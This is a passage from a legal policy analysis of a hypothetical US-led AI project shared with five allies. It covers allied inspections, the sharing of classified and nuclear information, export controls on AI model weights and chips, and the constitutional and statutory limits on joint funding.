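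The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also lets an owner refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. The judge issues one if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the Secretariat chose it by the agreed procedures. For most types of plant, the government must also show that the plant has had no more than one routine inspection that year. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. Obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

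These rules meet most of Yoo's objections, since an American official authorises each visit and an American judge decides whether it can proceed if the owner objects. Congress also let the President refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Convention has no such general exception, so a refusal could be legal under US law and still break the treaty.

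Two smaller rules for chemical weapons inspections would matter a great deal for AI. Inspectors may not send samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. They also may not look at research data unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it, and Congress set the same limit on nuclear inspections in *22 USC 8122*. Chemical inspectors can do most of their job without research data, but AI inspectors would probably come mainly to see training records and experimental results, so an agreement with the allies would have to list these expressly.

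### The nuclear exclusion

The United States does not have to accept nuclear inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only of countries without nuclear weapons. President Johnson offered to accept them anyway in 1967. Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the offer helped persuade them to accept the treaty. In 1998, the United States signed the Additional Protocol, agreeing to stricter inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

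The American version of the Protocol lets the United States exclude any activity of "direct national security significance", along with related places and information. Countries without nuclear weapons do not get this clause. According to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States has "sole discretion" to decide what qualifies. It can also use managed access, which means letting inspectors in but controlling what they see. Because the exclusion is in the agreement itself, the United States can use it without violating the agreement. This is an advantage over the 1998 chemical weapons Act, where the President's right to refuse exists only in American law.

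The law Congress passed in 2006 to carry out the Protocol makes the exclusion compulsory for Energy and Defense Department sites of direct national security significance. The United States may not include these sites on the list it gives the IAEA, and inspectors may not visit them. The law does not authorize showing inspectors classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. Government staff must accompany inspectors at all times, and the President must have the security risks at inspected sites assessed at least every five years.

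None of this applies to AI inspections, but Congress would probably turn to this wording first. In a law on the example project, it could shut the allies out completely, because the project belongs to the Energy Department and would almost certainly have national security significance. The IAEA could accept the exclusion because American inspections were mostly meant to set an example. The findings that open the 2006 Act describe them as "completely voluntary". The five allies would be paying for the project they want to check, and an exclusion at Washington's sole discretion would leave them very little to inspect.

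A narrower clause would suit them better. The United States could exclude named military models or particular rooms, and promise to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question whenever it refused access. The 1998 Act already has a tool for this, the facility agreement, which lists the areas, computers, records and data at a site that inspectors may and may not examine.

### Government sites and private laboratories

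The Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, but it does not stop the government from showing visitors around its own buildings. The President could therefore agree, without Congress, to let allied inspectors into the Energy Department's data centres, as long as they saw nothing that a statute protects. Contractors who work there could accept inspection as a term of their contracts.

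Inspecting a private laboratory's own premises may require a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that federal safety inspectors needed one to search a company's workplace if the owner objected. An administrative warrant was enough if the government chose the site under reasonable general standards. The same rule would probably apply to foreign inspectors, since they would be entering under a federal law and with federal escorts.

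In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996), Richard Shiffrin told the Senate that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would satisfy the Fourth Amendment. He expected most owners to consent, since the chemical industry supported the Convention. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government could get an administrative warrant, partly because the industry was already under heavy environmental regulation and had less reason to expect privacy. For an undeclared site, the government might need probable cause. Without it, the inspection might not go ahead, but the United States would still be complying with the Convention, which allows a government to take account of its constitutional duties on searches.

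Pilon objected to using heavy regulation to justify weaker privacy protection, because the government could then weaken a company's protection by regulating it more. The Supreme Court has since become more cautious. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel registers, it said it had recognised only four industries as regulated closely enough to lose most of their privacy: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. AI laboratories would have a strong case for staying off that list. A law on AI inspections should therefore provide for warrants and set neutral rules for choosing sites, such as the amount of computing power a laboratory uses.

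The simplest solution for the example project is consent. The department could require every laboratory it hires to admit allied inspectors to the parts of its premises where it does the project's work. The right to enter would then come from a contract, as Yoo recommended. But the contract wouldn't cover a model the laboratory was developing for its own customers. If the allies wanted to inspect that as well, Congress would have to pass a law.

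#### Trade secrets

Laboratories would also worry about their trade secrets, such as training methods and the choice of data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses one. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, bars federal employees from revealing a company's secrets unless the law authorises them to. The department would therefore need legal authority to give a laboratory's training records to a Dutch inspector.

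Yoo saw a further problem if an inspector steals a company's secrets. The company might have nobody to sue, because the inspectors have immunity under the Convention and the usual law on suing the government covers only the acts of its own employees. The 1998 Act deals with this by allowing claims against the United States for losses that the inspectors cause. An AI law could copy that provision, though money may do little to compensate a laboratory whose method has reached a foreign competitor.

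### Who may show an ally classified material?

For most secrets, the President and the officials he authorizes decide what allied inspectors may see. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine repair base because the Navy refused him a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the refusal. The Court said that the President's authority over national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

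*Egan* was about keeping secrets from an employee, so applying it to secrets shared with an ally is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because Congress has accepted such sharing. Under 50 U.S.C. 783, it is a crime for a government employee to give classified information to a foreign government's representative unless the President or the head of the agency has specifically authorised the disclosure. The Secretary of Energy can therefore approve many disclosures without new legislation. The Court in *Egan* also left room for Congress to set different rules, as it has for nuclear weapons.

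The basic rules on classification are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. The department could therefore classify a model that a laboratory trains for the project, but would find it harder to classify one that the laboratory trained on its own. An agency generally cannot pass another agency's secrets to a foreign government without the other agency's consent or an instruction from the President. This could slow inspections if, for example, the National Security Agency supplied some of the project's tests.

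The National Disclosure Policy adds conditions for classified military information, meaning classified information that the Defense Department controls or has the main interest in. Officials must find that the disclosure is consistent with American foreign policy and military security, that the ally will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and that the United States will gain at least as much as it gives. An interagency committee can approve exceptions. The policy would probably cover a model that selects targets but not one that designs batteries, even if the Energy Department had classified the battery model.

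The ally also has to promise to protect the information it receives, use it only for the agreed purpose and not pass it to a third country without permission. The United States has general security agreements on these terms with many governments, including one with Japan from 2007. These agreements don't oblige the United States to disclose anything. The rule about third countries would complicate a project with five allies, because a Japanese inspector could not discuss a classified finding with a German one unless the United States had cleared it for both governments.

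### When a model contains nuclear secrets

The President's ordinary power over secrets does not extend to Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The executive order on classification expressly leaves the Act's requirements in place.

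If the Energy Department trains a model on secret weapons designs, the weights should almost certainly count as Restricted Data, because someone with a copy might be able to extract the designs. The law is less clear about a model that has seen only public material but can work out a weapon design by itself. The Act's definition depends on what the data is about, not who produced it, so the design would seem to be Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it down. It is much harder to say whether the weights would be Restricted Data too.

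The closest case is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the Atomic Energy Act still applied. The government dropped the case when other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on that argument.

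The Atomic Energy Act allows the United States to share Restricted Data with another government, but generally only for listed purposes and under an agreement submitted to Congress. Britain has had such an agreement since 1958, and it covers weapon design. Japan has no such agreement, so an American official who showed a Japanese inspector a weapon design could be committing a crime, even if the President had approved the visit. The department can avoid much of this legal risk by keeping its nuclear weapons models on separate computers and leaving them out of the agreement with the allies.

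### Four requests from an evaluator

Suppose Japan sends an evaluator to the example project to check whether a new model is safe to release. She has a Japanese security clearance, and the two governments have agreed that she may see material classified up to Secret.

She asks first for the results of the department's own safety tests, which is the easiest request to grant. If the results are classified, the Secretary can authorise the disclosure. The National Disclosure Policy would apply to any tests of military skills. The department would have to withhold results that reveal nuclear weapons information, but it could probably tell her that it had run such tests and whether the model had passed, if a classification officer agreed.

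Next the inspector wants the logs. Training logs show how the laboratory built the model, so the department needs the laboratory's permission to share them, which it could have obtained in the contract. Usage logs are harder to share because they may contain another agency's secrets or personal details about Americans, which the Privacy Act protects. The department might have to remove so much that she would learn very little from the rest.

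The inspector would learn more by testing the model herself. She could do this at a terminal in the data centre with an American escort, much as a chemical inspector takes samples at a plant. But nobody knows in advance what the model will write. If it might produce weapon designs, the department could put a filter between her and the model, or have an American run her questions and remove the forbidden answers. This is managed access, and its usual weakness is that she has to trust the people doing the filtering.

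Finally, she asks for a copy of the weights. The authority to disclose secrets may be enough to let her examine them on site, unless they contain Restricted Data. Taking a copy to Tokyo would also require compliance with export law, and an inspector seems unlikely to need one. The department could instead give her a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If she can compute the code herself on the department's machines, she could use it to check that the department later releases the same model she tested.

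## What does export-control law require before an ally gets the technology?

An ally that wants its own copy of the weights has to satisfy export law as well as the rules on secrets. In December 2026, an unclassified, general-purpose model can probably go to a close ally without a licence, but a model built for weapons probably needs one, even if the ally is Britain. Licence-free export of general-purpose models depends on the Commerce Department having no standing rule on model weights, and the department could write one very quickly.

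### Commerce and State

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls technology with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each item on the Commerce Control List has a code, which determines the countries for which exporters need a licence. The regulations also cover unlisted items, but exporters need a licence for these only in special cases, such as exports to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company. The regulations do not cover most published material.

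The State Department controls weapons and other military items through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. It has its own list, the US Munitions List, and an item on it needs either a licence or an exemption for almost any destination. If an exporter doesn't know which regime covers an item, State decides. (The Energy Department runs a narrower regime for civil nuclear technology, which might matter for a model trained to design reactors.)

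No agency seems to have published a classification for a model like the one in the example project, so much of this table is inference.

| | If Commerce controls it | If State controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most advanced AI chips are on the list, but none of the five allies is a country that needs a licence for them | Only chips designed for a military system |
| Model weights | Not on the list since November 2026, so usually no licence for an ally | Licence or exemption needed if the model is built for a listed weapon or contains technical data about one |
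| Training code | Published code is outside the regulations, and private code is probably not on the list | Same test as for weights |
| Technical help | Mostly free in itself, though any technology the helper reveals counts as an export | Help with a weapon is a "defense service" and needs approval, even inside the United States |

A model trained to pick targets for the Air Force would very probably be a military item, as software directly related to a weapon system, while a model that designs batteries would not. For models between these two, the source of funding can matter. The Munitions List includes some developmental electronics simply because the Defense Department paid for them, unless the contract says they are for both civil and military use. It's uncertain whether model weights could come under that entry, but if the Pentagon helps fund the project, it would be sensible for the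 contracts to say that the work is for both uses.

General-purpose models don't fit either regime well. Just Security has pointed out that current frontier models can probably generate technical information that the arms regulations cover, and that a user needs only ordinary access to ask for it. The department might therefore lawfully send Japan a copy of a science model that could then write missile guidance code. Whether the model's weights would then count as missile data is as unsettled as the similar question about nuclear secrets.

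### A Dutch engineer inside the project

Technology can be exported without leaving the country. If a Dutch engineer at one of the project's laboratories in California receives controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to the Netherlands. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

The Commerce and State Departments determine nationality differently. Commerce uses an engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats someone who was born a Chinese citizen and later naturalised in the Netherlands as Dutch. State considers every citizenship she has ever held, so releasing military technical data to her would also be an export to China, which State refuses as a matter of policy. A laboratory could therefore let her work on the battery model without any paperwork, but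 not on the targeting model.

She also has to receive the technology itself, which the regulations call a release. This condition became important on 12 June 2026, when Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order made no exception for allies. It extended to foreigners in the United States, including the company's own employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

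The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay from that month, doubts that the order was lawful. Somebody who types a question into a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce itself said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The rule on deemed exports also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. Commerce's best reply is probably that users could copy the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that the comparison with object code defeats this reply.

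Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to the Harvard essay, he also suggested that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, since the user obviously receives the answer. But Commerce's letter was about the models and didn't mention particular answers. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for excluding the Dutch. A company challenged the order in federal court on 23 June.

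For the example project, the dispute matters mainly for allied staff who only use the model. If the essay is right, they can do so without a deemed export, at least as long as the model's output contains nothing controlled. The argument is weaker for an engineer who handles the weights, because even the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. A lawyer could still argue that weights are more like object code, since a machine runs them and no human can read them. The one time Commerce listed weights, it classified them as technology, but it has since deleted that entry.

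### The rise and fall of the control on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights on the Commerce list, under the code 4E091. Its aim, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in eighteen close allies if they met the security conditions. The eighteen included all five example allies.

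On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind it. Commerce did not do so for eighteen months, so the rule remained formally in place while companies guessed at the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. The control on weights was therefore still formally in place when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but Commerce did not rely on it.

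The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that Commerce never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the export-control code for model weights among the deletions. Nothing has replaced it. Commerce went back to controlling chips, and a finished model is again an unlisted item.

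#### Chips and rented computing

Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to several groups of countries that Commerce considers risky, including those under an American arms embargo, such as China. They now also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce fears that buyers will pass the chips on. Shipments to American companies and their subsidiaries in those five countries are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The example project could send chips to Britain, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands or Australia without a licence, but it would need one for Singapore if that country joined later.

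A second control applies in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Commerce adds together data centres networked to work as one. The control also applies if the use changes later. If the British host of the project's chips rented its spare capacity to a Chinese AI company, it could need an American licence for chips that had been in Britain for years.

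These controls also apply to what the allies contribute. Commerce kept a rule that extends US control to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever the chips are going. If a Japanese ministry bought chips made in Taiwan and lent them to the project, it would probably still need Washington's permission to move them to Malaysia afterwards.

No bill on AI chips or remote access appears to have become law by early December 2026. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 Act to remote use of controlled items. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The November rule addresses part of the same problem without new legislation by putting conditions on the chips rather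 than on the rental itself.

### The exemptions for government transfers

If a transfer needs permission, a government project has some routes that a private company lacks. The main one under Commerce's rules is a licence exception, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* defines as permission to export under stated conditions without the licence that would otherwise be required. The exception for governments, called GOV, is in the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It covers exports by American agencies and exports to the agencies of "cooperating governments", which include all five allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security has used the French embassy in India as an example of a permitted recipient, but the French embassy in Belarus would not qualify. GOV also covers nuclear safeguards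 and chemical weapons inspections, and Commerce could presumably amend it to add AI inspections.

An American agency can use licence exception GOV for its own official business, or to carry out a programme with foreign governments that is "authorized by law" and that the President controls by other means. The arms regulations have a similar exemption, in 22 CFR 126.4, for transfers by or for the US government. This exemption comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which requires no licence if the transfer is for an agency's official use or carries out an authorised programme of foreign assistance or sales.

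These exemptions work well if the Energy Department wants to run its own model at an American facility in Britain. They are less reliable if Britain is to have its own copy, because the department then needs a lawful programme under which to transfer it. A joint AI project is not obviously foreign assistance and not exactly a sale. The department could argue that its general research statutes are enough, but such arguments have been riskier since the tariff case. An Act of Congress that created the project and mentioned sharing the weights would remove most of the doubt.

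#### The AUKUS exemption

Britain and Australia have another route through AUKUS, their 2021 security partnership with the United States. To help the three countries share defence technology, Congress told the President in December 2023 to exempt Britain and Australia from most arms licensing once their export controls were comparable to America's. The State Department found in August 2024 that both met that condition, and the exemption, 22 CFR 126.7, took effect that September.

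A transfer qualifies only if the item stays within the territory of the three countries, the American party is registered with the State Department, and the British or Australian party is on a list of authorised users that its own government helps to draw up. Both parties must keep records, and classified items also need the usual security arrangements. A separate list excludes some technologies, including anti-tamper measures, so the department sending a military model would have to check it against that list first.

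This does not benefit three of the five allies. If a German engineer got access to military weights through the British data centre, that would count as a transfer to Germany too, and it would need the State Department's approval.

#### Ordinary licences, and when Congress hears about them

Sending a military model to Germany, Japan or the Netherlands would usually require an ordinary licence from the State Department. If American engineers will also help the ally adapt it, State must approve a separate agreement. State can refuse, or attach conditions on who may use the model and where.

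State must also notify Congress of large arms exports before it issues the licence. For NATO members, Japan, Australia and a few others, the long-standing thresholds are $25 million for "major defense equipment" and $100 million for other defence articles and services, though President Trump told officials in April 2025 to ask Congress to raise them. Once notified of an export to one of these countries, Congress has 15 days to pass a joint resolution against it. The President can veto the resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, although members sometimes get changes by informally delaying a sale.

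These thresholds are hard to apply to a file because they depend on the value of the contract, and a copy of the weights costs almost nothing to make. But if Japan had paid $500 million into the project and the copy was part of what it got in return, a cautious department would treat the threshold as met. The lower threshold could also apply. An item counts as major defence equipment if it is on the more sensitive part of the Munitions List and cost over $50 million to develop, and a frontier model would easily exceed that figure.

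The Arms Export Control Act's duty to notify Congress applies to licence applications, and a parallel duty applies to government-to-government sales. A transfer under the AUKUS exemption seems to fall under neither, so Britain might get a military model without any notice to Congress, while a transfer of the same model to Japan would have to wait 15 days. Commerce Department licences for exports to allies generally don't go to Congress.

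### What the ally has to promise

An ally that receives a military item needs the State Department's written approval to pass it to another country or user, or to use it for a new purpose. For sensitive items, the ally normally signs a certificate agreeing to these limits. When the US government is the seller, the Arms Export Control Act requires the recipient to accept similar limits and to protect the item about as well as the United States would. Britain and Australia can transfer items between themselves under the AUKUS exemption if the sender and recipient are both authorised users.

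These promises would be awkward for a project with five members. Suppose Britain fine-tunes the targeting model on its own data and wants to show the result to the Netherlands. The new weights still contain the American ones, so the State Department would almost certainly regard them as American technology and expect Britain to ask permission first. Allies already complain that a single American component in an ordinary weapon means they need US approval to transfer the whole system.

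Civilian weights raise the opposite problem. They remain subject to the Commerce regulations after they reach Britain, but few re-exports of unlisted items need a licence. On a plain reading, a British company could send the weights on to most of the world, perhaps even to a Chinese firm that isn't on a blacklist. To prevent that, the United States would have to write the restriction into its agreement with the allies or bring back a control on weights. The agreement is probably the better place, since the allies would at least know the terms before they paid.

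### Sending the weights to Britain, and then to Japan

Take a finished science model, trained by one of the project's laboratories and owned by the Energy Department. The department wants to put a copy in a data centre that the British government runs. Its lawyers would check the following:

1. Is the copy classified, or does it contain Restricted Data? If so, the rules on disclosing secrets apply first.
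2. Is it a military item? A general science model probably isn't, so Commerce has jurisdiction and not State.
3. Is it on the Commerce list? Weights have had no entry since November 2026.
4. Does anything about the recipient or the use require a licence? A British government data centre should raise no problem, unless Commerce has sent a letter like the one to Anthropic.

The department can then send the file. It should also check that the data centre isn't renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, though that affects the chips and not the weights.

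If the department only wants to store a backup in Britain, it may not be exporting anything. Under both regimes, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody else can unlock it, as long as the owner does not deliberately store it in an embargoed country or Russia. But somebody has to decrypt the model to run it, and handing over a key can need the same permission as handing over the weights. This might affect Forethought's plan to give each founder one part of the encrypted weights. A single part is useless alone, so the legal issue would probably arise once foreign holders had enough parts to recover the weights without the United States. If there were nine parts, any six were enough, and eight were held abroad, that would happen as soon as the parts were handed out.

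If the model is for military use, State has jurisdiction, and the department would look at the AUKUS exemption. That exemption requires that the laboratory be registered, the data centre be an authorised user, and the model not be on the excluded list. If the department itself sends the file as part of a programme that Congress has authorised, it could use the exemption for government transfers instead.

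The science model would go to Japan on the same terms as to Britain, because an unlisted item needs no licence for either country. Japan has no AUKUS exemption for the military model, so the department would need either an authorised government programme or a State Department licence. Japan would have to promise not to pass the weights on, and Congress might have to be notified, depending on the weights' value. Japan would also have to ask for permission again before it moved the model to a different user, for example from its defence ministry to a company that builds drones.

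### Which limits the President can lift

The executive branch controls most of the Commerce Department's export rules. It can add model weights to the control list or remove them, write a new exception for members of the project, or send one company a letter. Under the November rule, the Commerce Secretary can add any country to those that need a licence for advanced chips, after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Commerce also warned that it might downgrade the status of countries that tolerate evasion. The regulations therefore give an ally that joins the project no lasting right to the chips or the weights, even if it needs no licence today.

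Courts are unlikely to offer much protection against such changes. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, and it barred courts from reviewing decisions to put items on the Munitions List. Constitutional claims remain possible. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks that either way, any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. Those protections could help a private laboratory that wanted to publish its own model, but would do little for an ally that wanted a copy of the government's.

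The President has less freedom to relax the rules on military exports. He can add an item to the Munitions List, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one. He can't stop notifying Congress of large licences, though he can shorten the wait by declaring an emergency. The statute also sets the basic limits on retransferring weapons the government has sold.

The President could extend an AUKUS-style exemption to Japan without a new Act, but it would be hard. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President exempt a country only through a binding agreement in which that country adopts export controls at least comparable to those of the US in several respects. Britain and Australia spent years trying to get broad exemptions under the ordinary rules before Congress wrote a special provision for them. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands would probably need a similar provision to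 get the same treatment before the project's first models were out of date.

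## Can the project spend and receive money jointly with allies?

The President cannot spend anything on a joint project unless a statute provides the money, although he can relax most of the Commerce Department's export rules without Congress. The Energy Department also needs a statute before it can keep and spend money from an ally. Some existing laws allow joint funding, but the most useful ones give that authority to the Defense Department and cover military equipment.

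### What the Appropriations Clause forbids

Under Article I of the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) describes control over spending as perhaps Congress's most important legislative tool.

The Supreme Court applies the Appropriations Clause even to people who relied on official advice. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had a disability annuity that he would lose if he earned too much. He asked a federal employee about the limit, got out-of-date information, and took extra work that put him over it. The Court held that he could not recover the lost payments, because the Treasury may pay only what a statute authorises. An ally that relied on the Secretary of Energy's promise of money would probably also lose in an American court, though it might have a claim under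 international law if the promise was binding.

A treaty would not solve this, since lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot appropriate money by itself. After the Senate approved the Jay Treaty, the House still had to vote on the money to carry it out, and in April 1796 it agreed by only 51 votes to 48.

Congress has a lot of freedom in how it provides money. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without an annual vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds CFPB's Funding Structure Constitutional* (2024) reports a 7–2 vote and quotes Justice Thomas's definition of an appropriation as a law that permits spending from a specified source of public money for designated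 purposes.

Congress could therefore give the example project a standing fund of allied contributions and licence fees, and let it spend the fund on training models for as long as the law remained in force. The Constitution sets a two-year limit on funding to raise and support armies, but the Attorney General advised in 1948 that this did not prevent longer funding for military aircraft. The same reasoning should cover a military model.

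The law creating the fund could probably be quite vague. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, notes that appropriations law accepts very broad delegations to the executive branch and often escapes judicial review. But the Appointments Clause problem would come back if a board with allied members decided how to spend the fund.

### Why the department cannot simply pool the money

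If Japan sends the Energy Department $500 million for the project, the department cannot simply add it to its own budget. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act (31 U.S.C. 3302) requires an official who receives money for the government, from any source, to deposit it in the Treasury. Unless another law provides otherwise, the money goes into the general fund, and the department needs an appropriation from Congress to spend it on the project.

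Congress often makes exceptions to this rule. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill, would let the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees "notwithstanding section 3302 of title 31". Similar wording would let the Energy Department keep allied contributions.

Without an exception, having somebody else hold the cash would be risky for the department. The Defense Department once required travel agents on military bases to pay part of their proceeds into a recreation fund for service members. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit held that this broke the Act, because the agents were paying to use government resources and the money belonged in the Treasury. A court might well treat a Tokyo bank account controlled by the Energy Department the same way. The Act does not cover money that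 Japan keeps and spends itself, because no American official has received it.

The Act also affects the allies' request for a share of revenue. Suppose the department promises the Netherlands 5% of its revenue and then licenses a model for $1 billion. The whole sum goes to the Treasury, and the Dutch get nothing until Congress appropriates their $50 million. Owning part of the model might give them a stronger claim, but that depends on the law of federal property.

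The Antideficiency Act bars federal employees from spending or committing more money than Congress has provided, or committing money before Congress provides it, unless a law allows it. The agency must report violations to the President and Congress. A deliberate violation is a crime, though prosecutors seem never to have brought a case.

A promise can violate this Act even if it doesn't name a sum. For example, the allies might ask the United States to pay for any damage that a jointly built model causes them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, has long held that agencies cannot make such open-ended promises without authority from Congress, because nobody can know whether the appropriation will cover the cost. The Act also generally bars the government from accepting voluntary services, so an ally that lends engineers to the project without charge should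 agree in writing that nobody will later ask the United States to pay them.

The easiest solution is for each government to pay its own staff and suppliers and then share equipment or results, instead of pooling money. The Genesis partnership with Japan seems to work this way, with each country investing its own money. The members of ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, likewise make much of their contribution by building components at home.

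Japan could also buy chips, keep ownership of them and let the project use them. The Energy Department's founding statute appears to allow this, because it lets the department use a foreign government's equipment and facilities with that government's consent. The electricity bill and the salaries of people who work across the whole project would be harder to divide this way.

### Ten years of funding

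The allies will want to know that the United States will keep paying until the project is finished. Congress normally funds the Energy Department one year at a time, and often does so late. Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which contains that year's energy funding, did not become law until 23 January 2026.

If the department signed an unconditional promise to pay for ten years, it would break the Antideficiency Act unless Congress had authorised the promise. The National Constitution Center explains that agencies often need multi-year contracts, so Congress lets them commit money it has not yet appropriated, though they cannot pay until it does. Congress can also provide several years of money at the start, as the CHIPS Act of 2022 did for semiconductor subsidies, with money for each of five fiscal years.

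Without a law of either kind, the agreement would have to make the American share depend on future appropriations, as the partnership with Japan does. Congress could then withhold most of the money for a year, as it did with the ITER reactor. The United States agreed in 2006 to contribute about 9% of the reactor's construction. For fiscal year 2008, the Bush administration asked for $160 million, and Congress provided less than $11 million. The United States stayed in the project and later increased its payments, but the other ITER members had no way to make Congress pay on time.

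### Laws that already allow joint funding

Several statutes let an agency take an ally's money or share costs with it.

| Authority | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department gifts (42 U.S.C. 7262) | The department may accept money and property to help its work | The donor must be making a gift, and the department follows its terms as far as possible |
| Defense contributions (10 U.S.C. 2608) | The Defense Department may accept money and property from foreign governments | The contribution must be for that department's use, and Congress controls the release of the money |
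| Cooperative research agreements (15 U.S.C. 3710a) | A federal laboratory may keep and use a partner's money, staff and equipment | The laboratory may not pay its partner, and American businesses get preference |
| Joint defence research (10 U.S.C. 2350a) | The Defense Department may develop military equipment with allies | The work must improve conventional defence, and the partners must share costs fairly |
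| Foreign contributions to joint projects (10 U.S.C. 2350i) | The Defense Department may add an ally's payment to its own accounts | The payment may cover only that ally's share of the costs, and the project must improve conventional defence |
| Arms Export Control Act, section 27 | The President may agree to develop or produce defence articles with allies | Each partner must bear a fair share of the cost and receive a fair share of the results, and Congress must get advance notice |

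The Energy Department's authority to accept gifts does not fit this arrangement, because a gift is given without anything in return and the five allies are paying for inspections, votes and vetoes. Japan could make a genuine gift and hope that Washington would choose to consult it, but Japan's parliament might not want to fund the project on those terms.

Allies have given the United States large sums before. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan, Germany and others pledged about $54 billion towards American military costs, much of it in cash. Congress passed the Defense Department's contribution law in October 1990 so that the department could accept this money, and passed another Act the next year to release it. The contributors wanted the United States to fight the war, but they didn't get seats on a board that ran it.

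A cooperative research agreement is the closest fit among the legal arrangements available to Energy Department laboratories. Congress designed these agreements mainly for companies and universities. The statute's list of possible partners ends with "other persons", and it isn't clear that this includes a foreign government. Even if it does, the statute covers particular research projects at particular laboratories. After the tariff case, it would be a weak basis for a programme costing tens of billions of dollars. An ally can also pay a laboratory to do research for it, but it would then be a customer, with rights to the research it ordered and no say in the rest of the project.

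#### The military statutes

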